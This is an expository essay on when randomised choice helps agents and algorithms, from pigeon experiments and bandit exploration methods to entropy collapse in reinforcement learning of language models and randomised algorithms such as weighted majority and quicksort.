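Some animals seem to change from a deterministic policy to a random one when the deterministic one becomes too hard to remember. Armando Machado (1993) let pigeons peck a left key (L) or a right key (R) repeatedly, and fed them more often the more evenly their pecks covered all possible sequences of a given length. For sequences of length one, the best policy is to alternate, LRLR, which the pigeons routinely learned. For length two, it is to repeat LLRR, which produces LL, LR, RR and RL equally often. The pigeons learned this too, with slightly more difficulty.

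For length three, the best policy is to repeat LLLRLRRR. No pigeon learned it, and nearly all of them ended up pecking in sequences that were indistinguishable from independent coin tosses on a battery of statistical tests. The three patterns require a bird to remember its last one, two and three pecks respectively, and any shorter repeating pattern would leave out at least one of the eight sequences of length three. Random pecking requires no memory and covers all eight about equally in the long run.

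The experiment doesn't isolate memory as the cause. LLLRLRRR is hard to discover as well as to remember, and Icard accepts that both difficulties may have contributed. In an earlier experiment with the same ambiguity, Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer rewarded pigeons for producing many different sequences of eight pecks, and the birds again behaved as if at random.

Limited memory can also make an agent's behaviour look random even when randomness doesn't benefit the agent. *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2025) models a person who recalls a random selection of past experiences each time she makes a decision. She treats these as if they were her only experiences and takes whichever action then looks best. Her choices vary with what she recalls, although she never randomises deliberately.

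Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of mornings, and a person takes an umbrella if she thinks rain is more likely than not. She starts with no view either way and recalls five past mornings on average. On about 12 per cent of mornings, she recalls more wet mornings than dry ones and takes the umbrella, although the chance of rain is still 30 per cent. If she recalled 50 mornings on average, she would do so less than 1 per cent of the time. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that as the expected number of recalled experiences grows without limit, behaviour in their model approaches that of an agent with perfect memory. They also show that in many choices between two options, the person takes the better one more often.

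Randomising helps the absent-minded driver and harms the woman with the umbrella, but an observer would see unpredictable choices and a poor memory in both. Evidence that forgetful people or animals behave randomly therefore does not by itself show that they benefit from it. The pigeons' random pecking did earn them food, because the experiment rewarded variety.

### Programs that see only the present

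In reinforcement learning, many agents choose each action from their latest observation alone. Such a *memoryless* policy is enough if the observation reveals the full state. If several states look alike, the agent may repeatedly face what seems to be the same decision, as the absent-minded driver does.

Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan showed in 1994 how much this can matter. In their example, an agent moves between two rooms that look identical. In the first room, action A earns 1 and takes the agent to the second room, while action B loses 1 and leaves it where it is. In the second room the actions are reversed. An agent that always takes the same action earns 1 at most once, then loses 1 in every period. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total is at best 1 − 9 = −8. Choosing by a fair coin toss in every period has an expected value of 0. Scaling up the rewards and losses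 widens the gap without limit.

An agent with one bit of memory, enough to remember its last action, does better than one that flips a coin. It can alternate between A and B, which keeps it from getting stuck without any need for randomness. This earns 1 in every period, except for a possible loss in the first, and is worth 9 on average if the agent is equally likely to start in either room.

Sometimes the exact probabilities in a randomised policy don't matter. *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs* (Winterer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a POMDP (an MDP with partial observability) in which an agent has to reach a target but cannot tell apart some of the states on the way. No deterministic memoryless policy reaches the target with a probability above 0.5, but any policy that gives both available actions a positive probability in those states reaches it with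 probability 1. The agent may take a long time if the probabilities are poorly chosen, but it won't repeat the wrong action for ever.

Their method uses this to save computation. It first looks for a deterministic memoryless policy, which is simple to analyse. It then lets the agent randomise using a few fixed sets of probabilities, such as one that makes all actions equally likely, instead of searching through every possible set.

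### Uncertainty in new environments

An agent may also be unable to tell situations apart even when it can see them fully. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, trained an agent to name the item of clothing in a picture. It lost a point for each wrong answer and kept guessing about the same picture until it was right or had made 20 attempts. The picture determines the answer, so this is an ordinary MDP and the optimal policy is deterministic. But after training on 10,000 pictures, the agent still got some new ones wrong, and it repeated the same wrong answer on every attempt.

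Two variants did as well on the training pictures and better on new ones. One guessed at random after its first mistake. The other worked through the labels from most to least likely. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the agent could be in any of many possible worlds, each with its own labels for unfamiliar pictures, and doesn't know which. In effect, its limited training makes the environment partially observable.

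The best memoryless policy for this task chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. For example, if the agent thinks there is a 0.8 probability that a picture shows a shirt and a 0.2 probability that it shows a coat, the policy chooses "shirt" with probability 2/3 and "coat" with probability 1/3.

| Policy | Average number of wrong guesses |
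|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | 4.0 |
| "Shirt" half the time | 1.0 |
| "Shirt" with probability 0.8 (matching) | 1.0 |
| "Shirt" with probability 2/3 (square roots) | 0.8 |
| "Shirt", then "coat" | 0.2 |

Always answering "shirt" is the best policy for a single guess, as in the card task, but it is the worst policy here because one time in five the agent makes the same mistake 20 times. Probability matching does no better than a fair coin. Using the best-weighted coin avoids most of the mistakes made by always answering "shirt", but an agent that remembers its first answer makes only a quarter as many mistakes as one using that coin.

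Adding randomness everywhere is a poor general remedy. Ghosh and colleagues show this with a maze shaped like a branching tree. At each level the agent goes left or right, and the goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right of the bottom level. If the agent ends anywhere else, it returns to the top. A deterministic memoryless agent repeats the same path for ever and finds the goal only half the time. The best memoryless agent tosses a coin at the top, then keeps going in the same direction, so each descent succeeds with probability 1/2.

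If the tree has ten levels of choices and the agent also strays from its direction 10 per cent of the time at each of the nine lower levels, each descent succeeds with a probability of only 0.5 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.19. If the agent tosses a fair coin at every level, the probability is less than 0.001. Randomness helps at the top, where the agent doesn't know which way to go, but lowers its chance of success at the later levels, where it does know. Standard methods that reward entropy in every state encourage randomness at all levels, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that they can perform arbitrarily badly as a result. An agent with a memory would go left once and, if that failed, go right.

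They also tested a practical method on four video games with computer-generated levels. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalises them for disagreeing and combines them into one. After training on 200 levels, it did better on new levels than a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus in three of the games and about as well in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, the standard algorithm ended up worse on new mazes than the random policy it had started from. The combined policies were still memoryless, so the agent could not adapt as it played.

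### What memory costs

An agent that can store its whole history, or the belief state that summarises it, again faces an ordinary MDP and gains nothing from randomising. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, calls any summary good enough for this a sufficient information state.

Often much less memory is enough. Winterer and colleagues describe a space shuttle that carries goods between two stations but sees only empty space unless it is facing one of them. To choose where to go next, it has to remember which station it visited last. Their method, *observation splitting*, finds states that look alike but always follow different observations or actions, and gives them different labels. A memoryless policy can then treat them differently, as if it remembered the previous step. This adds no states to the model, but it works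 only where the previous step distinguishes the states.

An agent with imperfect memory may do worse when it has more information. Board constructs variants of the driver's problem in which this can happen in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*. The standard theory rules it out for an agent with perfect memory.

Finding the best way to use a memory is also hard. Winterer and colleagues note that no algorithm can compute an optimal policy for every partially observable problem that has no fixed end. With a fixed end and limited memory, computing one is possible in principle but impractical even for small problems. Searching only memoryless policies is easier, but still NP-hard. An engineer may therefore have good reason to randomise a simple agent's choices even when a larger memory would work better.

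## Random exploration while learning

A diner who can judge a restaurant only by eating there has to balance using what she already knows (*exploitation*) against finding out more (*exploration*). The two conflict when she would learn nothing from the meal she expects to enjoy most.

Suppose she is in town for two nights. Her usual restaurant is worth 0.6 to her every time. A new one is either always excellent, worth 1, or always bad, worth 0, and she thinks these equally likely. Two dinners at the usual place are worth 1.2. If she tries the new one first, she can go back if it is excellent and return to her usual place if it is bad, which is worth

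0.5 × (1 + 1) + 0.5 × (0 + 0.6) = 1.3.

If she explores, she does worse by an average of 0.1 on the first night and better by 0.2 on the second. On a one-night visit she can't use what she learns, so she should eat at the usual place.

If she tosses a fair coin to choose where to eat on the first night, she can expect 1.25, halfway between 1.2 and 1.3. She does better by choosing to explore than by leaving it to chance. As with the agent listening for the tiger, some deterministic plan is at least as good as any random one. Icard notes that the same holds for any learner with prior beliefs about the rewards of its options.

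### Four ways to explore

Researchers usually study this conflict with the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Each option, or arm, pays out with its own unknown probability, and the agent sees only the result of the arm it chose. The agent's *regret* is the expected total reward from always choosing the best arm minus the expected total reward from its own choices.

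An agent that always picks the arm with the best record so far can get stuck on a worse one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms that pay out 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. The agent initially expects each arm to pay out half the time. If it tries the worst arm first and wins twice, it will probably keep choosing that arm, because its estimate for that arm settles near 70 per cent while its estimates for the other two stay at 50 per cent.

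In another of their examples, the agent has won 600 times in 1,000 tries with arm 1, 400 times in 1,000 with arm 2, and twice in five with arm 3. Arm 2 is almost certainly worse than arm 1, but arm 3 might be better. The main exploration methods treat this case differently.

*Random deviation at a fixed rate*, or ε-greedy exploration, picks an arm at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the best record. It tries arm 2 as often as arm 3, although there is little left to learn about arm 2. It also never stops deviating, however long the agent has been learning. With arms that pay 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time and ε = 0.1, the agent loses ten wins in every thousand rounds.

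*Thompson sampling* keeps a probability distribution for each arm's payout rate. In each round, the agent draws one possible rate from each distribution, picks the arm with the highest draw and updates that arm's distribution with the result. It therefore picks each arm with the probability that the arm is the best, which here is about 0.82, 0 and 0.18 for arms 1, 2 and 3. Some writers call this "probability matching", but the card subjects instead matched how often each colour came up. In the card task, Thompson sampling would soon bet on blue nearly every time.

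*Upper confidence bound* methods (UCB) give each arm an optimistic estimate and pick the highest. Chapelle and Li, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, use a version that simplifies to

*p* + √(*p* ln *t* / *m*) + ln *t* / *m*,

where *t* is the number of the round, *m* is how often the agent has tried the arm and *p* is the share of those tries that paid out. The three arms score about 0.68, 0.46 and 2.70. No payout rate can exceed 1, so the last score only reflects how few tries arm 3 has had. The agent keeps choosing arm 3 until its score falls below arm 1's.

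The *Gittins index* of an arm is the fixed payment per round that would be exactly as attractive as the arm, if the agent could switch to the payment at any time. The agent picks the arm with the highest index. Suppose the diner lives in the town and discounts each later dinner by a factor of 0.9. A payment of λ every night is worth 10λ to her. Trying the new restaurant is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9λ, because half the time she has a bad first night and takes the payment from then on. The two are equal at λ ≈ 0.91, so she should try the new restaurant unless her usual one is worth more than that a night. If her usual one is worth 0.95, she should never try the new one, even though it has an even chance of being better.

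| Method | Randomises? | Guarantee | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate deviation | Yes | Tries every arm again and again, but regret keeps growing in proportion to time | Almost none |
| Thompson sampling | Yes | Regret grows with the logarithm of time | One random draw per arm, if the distributions are simple |
| UCB | No, except for ties | Regret grows with the logarithm of time | One formula per arm |
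| Gittins index | No, except for ties | Highest expected discounted reward for the agent's prior beliefs, if the arms are independent | A separate planning problem for each arm |

No method that does well on every bandit can have regret that grows more slowly than the logarithm of time. With ten arms, one giving a reward half the time and the others 40 per cent of the time, the theoretical minimum is about 45 × ln *T* after a large number of rounds *T*, so each tenfold increase in *T* adds about 103. Over a million rounds, fixed-rate deviation with ε = 0.1 accumulates a regret of 9,000 from its deviations alone. In Chapelle and Li's simulations, the regret of both UCB and Thompson sampling grew logarithmically, with Thompson sampling lower and close to the minimum rate. But UCB has the same kind of guarantee without randomising, so the guarantee is not a reason to prefer a randomised method.

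Thompson sampling can also explore too late to be useful. On the two-night visit, it may send the diner to the usual restaurant on the first night and the new one on the second, when she can't use what she learns. It would earn her 1.225 on that visit, less than the coin would.

### Why learners randomise anyway

One reason is that the best plan is usually too hard to compute. A bandit with two arms and 100 rounds has about 4.6 million possible records of wins and losses, and one with ten arms has about 3 × 10²². Icard cites a proof that solving sequential decision problems exactly is intractable in general, and Murphy describes Thompson sampling as a common approximation to the full Bayesian calculation. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) notes that researchers derived neither Thompson sampling nor UCB from the step-by-step optimisation that yields a best plan.

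The Gittins index avoids the huge table of records by treating each arm separately, but this works only if trying one arm gives no information about the others. Russo and colleagues consider a commuter with 184,756 possible routes to work, many of which share roads, so trying one route gives information about others. With Thompson sampling, she draws a plausible travel time for each road and takes the route that would be quickest if those times were right, which ordinary route-finding software can identify. In their simulations, her choices soon came close to the best route. Fixed-rate deviation also randomises, but it learned far more slowly because a route picked at random from so many is seldom informative.

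Delayed results are another reason to explore at random. Chapelle and Li simulated a website choosing among ten items over a million rounds, with new items occasionally replacing old ones.

| Results arrive every | Regret with UCB | Regret with Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Round | 24,145 | 9,105 |
| 100 rounds | 37,141 | 11,550 |
| 1,000 rounds | 226,220 | 59,256 |

When results are delayed, UCB keeps making much the same choice until new ones arrive, so it can repeat a mistake hundreds of times, while Thompson sampling spreads its choices. The delay accounts for only part of UCB's higher regret, which was already 2.65 times that of Thompson sampling with no delay and rose to 3.82 times with the longest delay. Researchers have since adapted deterministic methods to delayed results.

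Learners that act in parallel have a similar problem. Suppose ten web servers share the records for the three arms above and must all choose at once. All ten pick arm 3 if they use UCB, but an average of 1.8 pick it if they use Thompson sampling, with a 14 per cent chance that none does. A central scheduler could send exactly two servers to arm 3, so the random draws substitute for coordination.

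The agent's prior beliefs may also be wrong. Icard points out that good priors are hard to form, and that a plan that is optimal under bad ones may be a bad plan. Thompson sampling tolerates some errors in the prior better than others. In one of Chapelle and Li's tests, it started without the information that all the payout rates were 10 per cent or lower, and still did better than UCB. But when Russo and colleagues let traffic on different roads rise and fall together, a commuter who treated the roads as independent did substantially worse than one who allowed for the connection.

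If an agent is certain that an option is worthless, neither Thompson sampling nor the best plan for its beliefs will ever try it. The main advantage of fixed-rate deviation is that it will. It also keeps checking whether conditions have changed, which is one of the reasons for randomising that Lebichot, Guex and colleagues (2018) list in *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration*. A fixed schedule that tried each option every hundredth round would have both advantages without randomness, unless an opponent who knew the schedule were setting the payouts.

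Chapelle and Li also compared the methods on a more realistic problem. They used real advertisements and page visits, but simulated the clicks so they could work out what each choice would have earned. Over four days, each method chose from an average of 1,364 advertisements per visit. The figures below are for each method's best setting.

| Method | Share of possible clicks lost |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 3.72% |
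| A version of UCB | 4.14% |
| Fixed-rate deviation | 4.98% |
| Always the best estimate so far | 5.00% |
| A random advertisement | 31.95% |

Fixed-rate deviation was hardly better than not exploring deliberately. Chapelle and Li suggest that the changing mix of visitors already produced some exploration, and that showing random advertisements lost too many clicks to justify the information gained. Thompson sampling did best when it was made less random by halving the spread of its draws. The standard version lost 3.81 per cent. In another simulation, reducing the spread often lowered the average regret, but a few runs then went very badly.

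### Variety without information

An agent can see many different observations and learn nothing from them. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, illustrate this with a machine that has a display and an alarm. The alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off the display. Play mode leaves the display on, showing random digits and colours that follow a rule the agent already knows.

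Engineers often encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for observations that are rare or hard to predict. Viteri and colleagues prove that such rewards can favour the display. With a standard bonus for rarely seen observations, an agent that plans for 64 steps or more always skips the inspection. With a reward for surprise, it skips the inspection whatever its discount factor. The display stays unpredictable even though there is nothing left to learn about it. A reward for the total information gained about how the world works avoids this fault when there are finitely many possibilities and the agent rules none of them out in advance.

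### When language models stop varying their answers

Developers encounter the exploration problem when they train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Training cannot reinforce a good method that the model never tries. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration comes mainly from the random sampling of *tokens*, the words or parts of words that make up each solution.

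The training tends to use up this randomness. A solution that is already likely comes up more often, earns more reward and becomes likelier still. Researchers track this by the average entropy of the model's choice of next token, and call a steep fall *entropy collapse*. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven models from four families. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73 per cent and the models made 76 per cent of their eventual improvement. The relation between the test score *R* and the entropy *H* closely fitted

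*R* = −*a* e^*H* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the data. The formula implies a ceiling of *b* − *a*, which the model reaches when its entropy is zero. Not all collapses are so fast. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy slid from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

Some loss of entropy is a normal result of successful learning, since varying a correct answer brings no benefit. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found better evidence of harm than a loss of entropy alone. They compared models in training with the original models, drawing the same number of solutions from each. The models in training solved problems faster at first but solved fewer in the end, and they gave fewer different answers to the problems they had not yet solved. Those problems provided no reward to learn from, so the narrowing must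 have spread from the problems the models had solved.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links the speed of the collapse to the variety of the training problems, the limits on each update and the reuse of old samples. It also finds that the more severe the collapse, the less closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

A model's total entropy does not distinguish variety among its correct solutions from variety among its mistakes. A model that always solves a problem, using four methods equally often, has an entropy of 2 bits. So does a model that solves it half the time by a single method and otherwise makes one of four equally likely mistakes. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) separate these components. They trained models of two sizes with six versions of the reward method and found that entropy did not predict which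 version would be most accurate. One version drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its models still solved 61 and 71 per cent of the problems in a standard mathematics test, where the best score for the larger size was 77.2 per cent. Entropy was generally higher in failed solutions than in successful ones, so keeping it high can preserve mistakes. Each version was trained only once at each size, so small differences between the versions mean little.

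### More randomness or better exploration?

The simplest remedy is to reward entropy directly, as some methods do to make a policy robust, but this has worked poorly here. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) cites tests in which a small entropy bonus had little effect, a large one made entropy rise sharply, and one that held entropy steady did not improve accuracy over the alternatives.

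*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the length of the solutions. The bonus makes thousands of unsuitable tokens more likely at every step. If one token in a thousand is unsuitable as a result, a solution of 100 tokens has a 90 per cent chance of containing no unsuitable tokens, but a solution of 3,000 tokens has only a 5 per cent chance. The maze agent that tossed a coin at every level had the same difficulty.

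Cui and colleagues instead restrained the updates on the small share of tokens that caused most of the fall in entropy. *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the method for users of the verl training software, reports average scores on seven mathematics tests. The better of Cui and colleagues' two techniques raised the average from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent for one with 32 billion. Once entropy had levelled off under the ordinary method, it was still more than ten times as high under this technique. When Yu and colleagues tried the other technique, it gave the best average score for their smaller model, but their larger model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps and never recovered.

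Another approach is to reward a group of attempts if any of them succeeds, which encourages the model to try different answers when it is unsure. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this worked better than an entropy bonus, and better than randomly changing the rewards for wrong answers, which could make the model worse.

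Song and colleagues adapted UCB by giving a bonus to final answers that the model had seldom tried. The bonus helped the model solve more training problems but did not reliably improve its test scores. They suspect that it sent the model back to wrong answers too often. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem stays wrong, unlike a slot machine, which may pay out after a failed try. Performance on new problems improved when they also penalised answers the model had tried more than four times.

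Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) provide the clearest test of whether exploration needs to be part of the finished model, in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*. They trained separate "explorer" models with a bonus for unfamiliar correct solutions, kept the shortest correct solution to each problem, and trained a "student" on these solutions without ever giving it the bonus. They report the following averages over five mathematics tests for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

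| Training | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| Ordinary reward | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| Ordinary reward, four times as long | 47.3% | 76.2% |
| Ordinary reward plus novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| Explorers and student, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| Explorers and student, repeated rounds | 51.8% | 83.0% |

Adding the bonus directly made the model's answers more varied but slightly less accurate in mathematics. It also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and other skills below those of the original model. The same kind of bonus helped when only the explorers received it. The student benefited from their successful discoveries without being trained on their failures. At this training budget, the gains levelled off after about three explorers and four rounds.

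A novelty bonus is not always needed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) rewarded a tool-using model for retrieving sets of documents that no other attempt in the batch had found. The model became able to solve four new problems but could no longer solve three others. A model trained only on correct answers gained more, perhaps because the original model already tried 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem.

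The gains in these experiments came mainly from controlling which solutions the model tried or learned from. The methods still generate solutions by random sampling, but adding randomness everywhere helped little.

### Training and deployment

An agent may need to vary its behaviour while learning but not afterwards. Song and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning theory, the usual aim of exploration is to find a deterministic policy. Once the diner knows which restaurant is better, she can stop trying the other. Punjwani and Goldblum never deploy their explorers, and they test the student with less random sampling than they use in training. In their main accuracy tests, Yu and colleagues remove the randomness altogether by always taking the most likely token.

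Variety remains useful after training if the user can make several attempts and check the results. A model with a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem has an 83 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts, but five copies of the same solution are no better than one. Song and colleagues therefore distinguish variety across training from variety within a batch of attempts. A model could try a new answer in every training round and still repeat that answer eight times within the round. When they penalised repetition within a batch, the model gave an average of 5.4 different answers in eight attempts at unsolved problems, compared with 4.8 under ordinary training. This variety need not be random, because a model that remembers its earlier attempts can work through different methods in order, as the clothing classifier could answer "shirt" and then "coat".

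An agent that keeps learning after deployment has to keep exploring, especially if its environment changes. Lebichot and colleagues describe a way to adjust how much it explores. Their agent finds its way through a network, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how randomly it moves. It takes the lowest-cost route at low temperatures and wanders at random at high ones. For a given amount of randomness, their method minimises the expected cost of the journey. An operator can lower the temperature when the network is familiar and raise it again when the network changes.

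## Randomised algorithms for prediction, search and estimation

Computer scientists also add random steps to algorithms that have nothing to explore and no visible opponent, and many of these algorithms then work better. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Worse Than Random*, argued that a random step can help only if some part of the original algorithm was doing worse than chance. Someone standing in a lava pit, for example, does better to run about at random than to stay put, but only because staying put is so bad. He argued that a programmer who has spotted such a fault can use that knowledge to write a deterministic algorithm that beats the random one.

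### A lock with 160,000 combinations

Yudkowsky's main example is a lock whose combination has four numbers, each with 20 possible values, so there are 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations. An algorithm that enters 0-0-0-0 every time never opens the lock unless that is the combination. Entering a random combination each time takes 160,000 attempts on average, with a 37 per cent chance of needing more. Going through the combinations in order takes about 80,000 attempts on average and never more than 160,000.

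Random entry beats repetition because a failed attempt provides information. Once 0-0-0-0 has failed, every other combination has a probability of 1/159,999 and 0-0-0-0 has practically none. If the lock changed its combination at random every second, a failed attempt would provide no information about the next one, and all three methods would be equally good. Random entry's advantage therefore depends on knowing that the combination stays the same, and the ordered search makes fuller use of that knowledge.

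An ordered search can also be inefficient. Many dial locks open if each number is within two of the correct one. On such a lock with 50 numbers and a three-number combination, trying 0-0-0, 0-0-1, 0-0-2 and so on wastes most attempts on near-duplicates, while a random attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Trying only every fifth number is better than either method.

| Method | Average attempts, first lock | Average attempts, dial lock |
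|---|---|---|
| The same combination every time | Usually never opens | Usually never opens |
| Every combination in order | 80,000 | 53,000 |
| A random combination each time | 160,000 | 1,000 |
| Every fifth number, in order | Usually never opens | 500 |

The dial shows both the strength and the weakness of Yudkowsky's position. The best method is deterministic, but choosing it requires knowing about the tolerance. Someone who doesn't know about the tolerance would open this lock in far fewer attempts by trying combinations at random than by searching in order, and on the first lock random search would need only twice as many attempts on average as the ordered search.

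Yudkowsky made the same argument about *hill climbing*, in which an algorithm starts from one candidate solution and keeps moving to a better neighbour. It can get stuck at a solution that is better than all its neighbours but far from the best. Restarting from random points often solves the problem. If one starting point in a hundred leads to the best solution, a thousand random starts will almost certainly include such a point. He credited the success to the knowledge that good solutions tend to have good neighbours. He noted that when a hill climber works badly, its programmer adjusts the formula that gives each neighbour its probability rather than looking for a better source of randomness.

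Noise can also hide a fault in an algorithm. In another of his examples, a simple neural network sees 70 blue cards and 30 red ones and predicts blue with a probability of 90 per cent, because each card changes its settings too much. The programmer mixes random cards into the training data until the prediction comes down to 70 per cent. But if the real cards came in a repeating order of seven blue and three red, the added cards could keep the network from learning it. Making each card change the settings less would have corrected the prediction without adding noise to the data.

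Apart from contests with an intelligent opponent, he allowed one exception: using everything one knows may cost more computation than it saves.

### Combining the advice of experts

Yudkowsky's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008) discusses a harder case, in which a randomised algorithm has a better mathematical guarantee than the deterministic original. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth devised the original, and Yudkowsky followed Avrim Blum's later presentation of it.

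The algorithm starts by giving each of *n* experts a weight of 1. In each round, the experts predict yes or no, and the algorithm chooses the prediction backed by more than half the total weight. Once the answer is revealed, it halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. The algorithm's performance guarantee holds regardless of how good the experts are or where the answers come from.

Let *m* be the number of mistakes the best expert makes, *M* the number the algorithm makes and *W* the total weight at the end. Whenever the algorithm is wrong, experts with at least half the weight were wrong, so halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. The best expert still has a weight of (1/2)^*m*, and *W* includes it. Therefore

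(1/2)^*m* ≤ *W* ≤ *n* × (3/4)^*M*.

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives −*m* ≤ log₂ *n* − *M* log₂(4/3), and so

*M* ≤ (*m* + log₂ *n*) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41(*m* + log₂ *n*).

The randomised version predicts yes with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind yes. Let *F*ᵢ be the share of the weight behind the wrong answer in round *i*. The chance of a mistake in that round is *F*ᵢ, so the expected number of mistakes *M* is the sum of the *F*ᵢ. Halving the weights of the wrong experts multiplies the total by 1 − *F*ᵢ/2. Since ln(1 − *x*) is never more than −*x*,

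−*m* ln 2 ≤ ln *W* ≤ ln *n* − ½ Σ *F*ᵢ,

which rearranges to

*M* ≤ 2*m* ln 2 + 2 ln *n* ≈ 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n*.

With 16 experts, the best of whom makes ten mistakes, the deterministic bound is 2.41 × 14 ≈ 34 mistakes and the randomised bound is 13.9 + 5.5 ≈ 19.

Blum explained that randomising "dilutes the worst case". If 51 per cent of the weight is behind the wrong answer, the deterministic rule is certain to be wrong, and the total weight falls by only about a quarter. The randomised rule loses the same weight but has only a 51 per cent chance of being wrong. If 10 per cent of the weight is behind the wrong answer, the deterministic rule is certain to be right, while the randomised rule has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong.

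### An adversary who can foresee only one rule

The randomised rule puzzled Yudkowsky because it looks like probability matching. If 70 per cent of the weight favours yes, the rule still predicts no 30 per cent of the time. The randomness doesn't serve as exploration, since the algorithm receives the same answers whatever it predicts.

Yudkowsky attributed the better bound to the worst-case analysis. The deterministic bound has to hold even against an adversary who knows the algorithm and always chooses the most damaging answer. The randomised bound assumes that the same adversary knows the weights but not the random draws. If the adversary had a copy of the random digits the algorithm uses, the predictions would be as random as before, but the better bound would no longer hold. He concluded that the randomised rule is no better at predicting, and that the proof assumes an adversary who can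 foresee the deterministic rule's predictions but not the randomised rule's. He expected the deterministic rule to do better on most real problems.

He also pointed out that a lower upper bound doesn't prove that one algorithm is better than another, because someone may later find a tighter bound for the other. Here, though, the difference isn't just due to a loose bound. Suppose there are two experts, one who always says yes and one who always says no. Over 20 rounds, an adversary can make any deterministic rule wrong every time, while one of the experts is wrong at most ten times. So no deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than twice the best expert's mistakes. If the adversary always makes the expert with more weight wrong, the randomised rule makes an average of 11.7 mistakes. With a copy of the random digits, the adversary could make that rule wrong all 20 times too.

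The resemblance to probability matching is also limited. If 70 per cent of the answers are yes and they come in random order, an expert who always says yes will have made about 40 fewer mistakes after 100 rounds than one who always says no. The second expert then has about 2⁻⁴⁰ of the first one's weight, so the randomised rule says yes almost every time. The rule keeps losing accuracy by randomising only if heavily weighted experts continue to disagree.

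The adversary has even more power in an *adversarial bandit*, where it sets the payouts of the slot machines and the player sees only the payout of the machine it chose. With two machines and 10,000 rounds, the adversary can set a payout of 0 on whichever machine a deterministic player is about to choose and 1 on the other. The player earns nothing, although one of the machines pays out at least 5,000 in total. This defeats every deterministic method, including UCB. EXP3, an algorithm that Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, keeps weights much as the expert algorithm does, but chooses at random and divides each payout by the probability of the choice. A payout of 1 from a machine that it had a one in ten chance of choosing therefore counts as 10, which compensates for the rounds in which it didn't choose that machine. If the payouts are fixed without knowledge of its draws, EXP3's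 expected total over the 10,000 rounds is at most about 310 below that of the better machine.

### Guarantees when the inputs are unknown

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed with Yudkowsky, and Steinhardt (2014), in *The Power of Noise*, took Aaronson's side. All three accept the averaging argument. Steinhardt quotes Aaronson's statement that "randomness provably never helps in average-case complexity", where the inputs have a fixed probability distribution. They disagree about whether an algorithm's designer should always assume such a distribution. Yudkowsky thought so, and considered it senseless to prepare for the worst case in an environment that isn't hostile.

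Steinhardt's main reply comes from software engineering. Programmers build large programs from components they reuse in many places, and each component has to work for any permitted input. If a component works well only for inputs with a certain distribution, nobody can check that condition by looking at a single input. And if program A calls B, B calls C, and C needs inputs with a particular distribution, then B and usually A will need assumptions about their own inputs too. A worst-case guarantee avoids both problems because it holds for every permitted input.

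Quicksort, a standard way to sort lists, picks one item as a pivot, splits the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, and then sorts each part in the same way. If it always takes the first item as the pivot, a list of 1,000 items that is already in order takes 499,500 comparisons. With random pivots, the expected number is about 11,000 for every list of distinct items. A list in perfectly random order would also take about 11,000 comparisons with the first item as the pivot, so randomising gains nothing on average over such lists. Random pivots are still useful because people often sort lists that are already nearly in order, and always taking the first item is slow on those lists.

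Merge sort, another sorting method, supports Yudkowsky's principle here because it is deterministic and never needs more than 8,977 comparisons for 1,000 items. However, it usually takes extra working memory, and someone had to invent it, whereas a programmer can add a random pivot to quicksort in one line.

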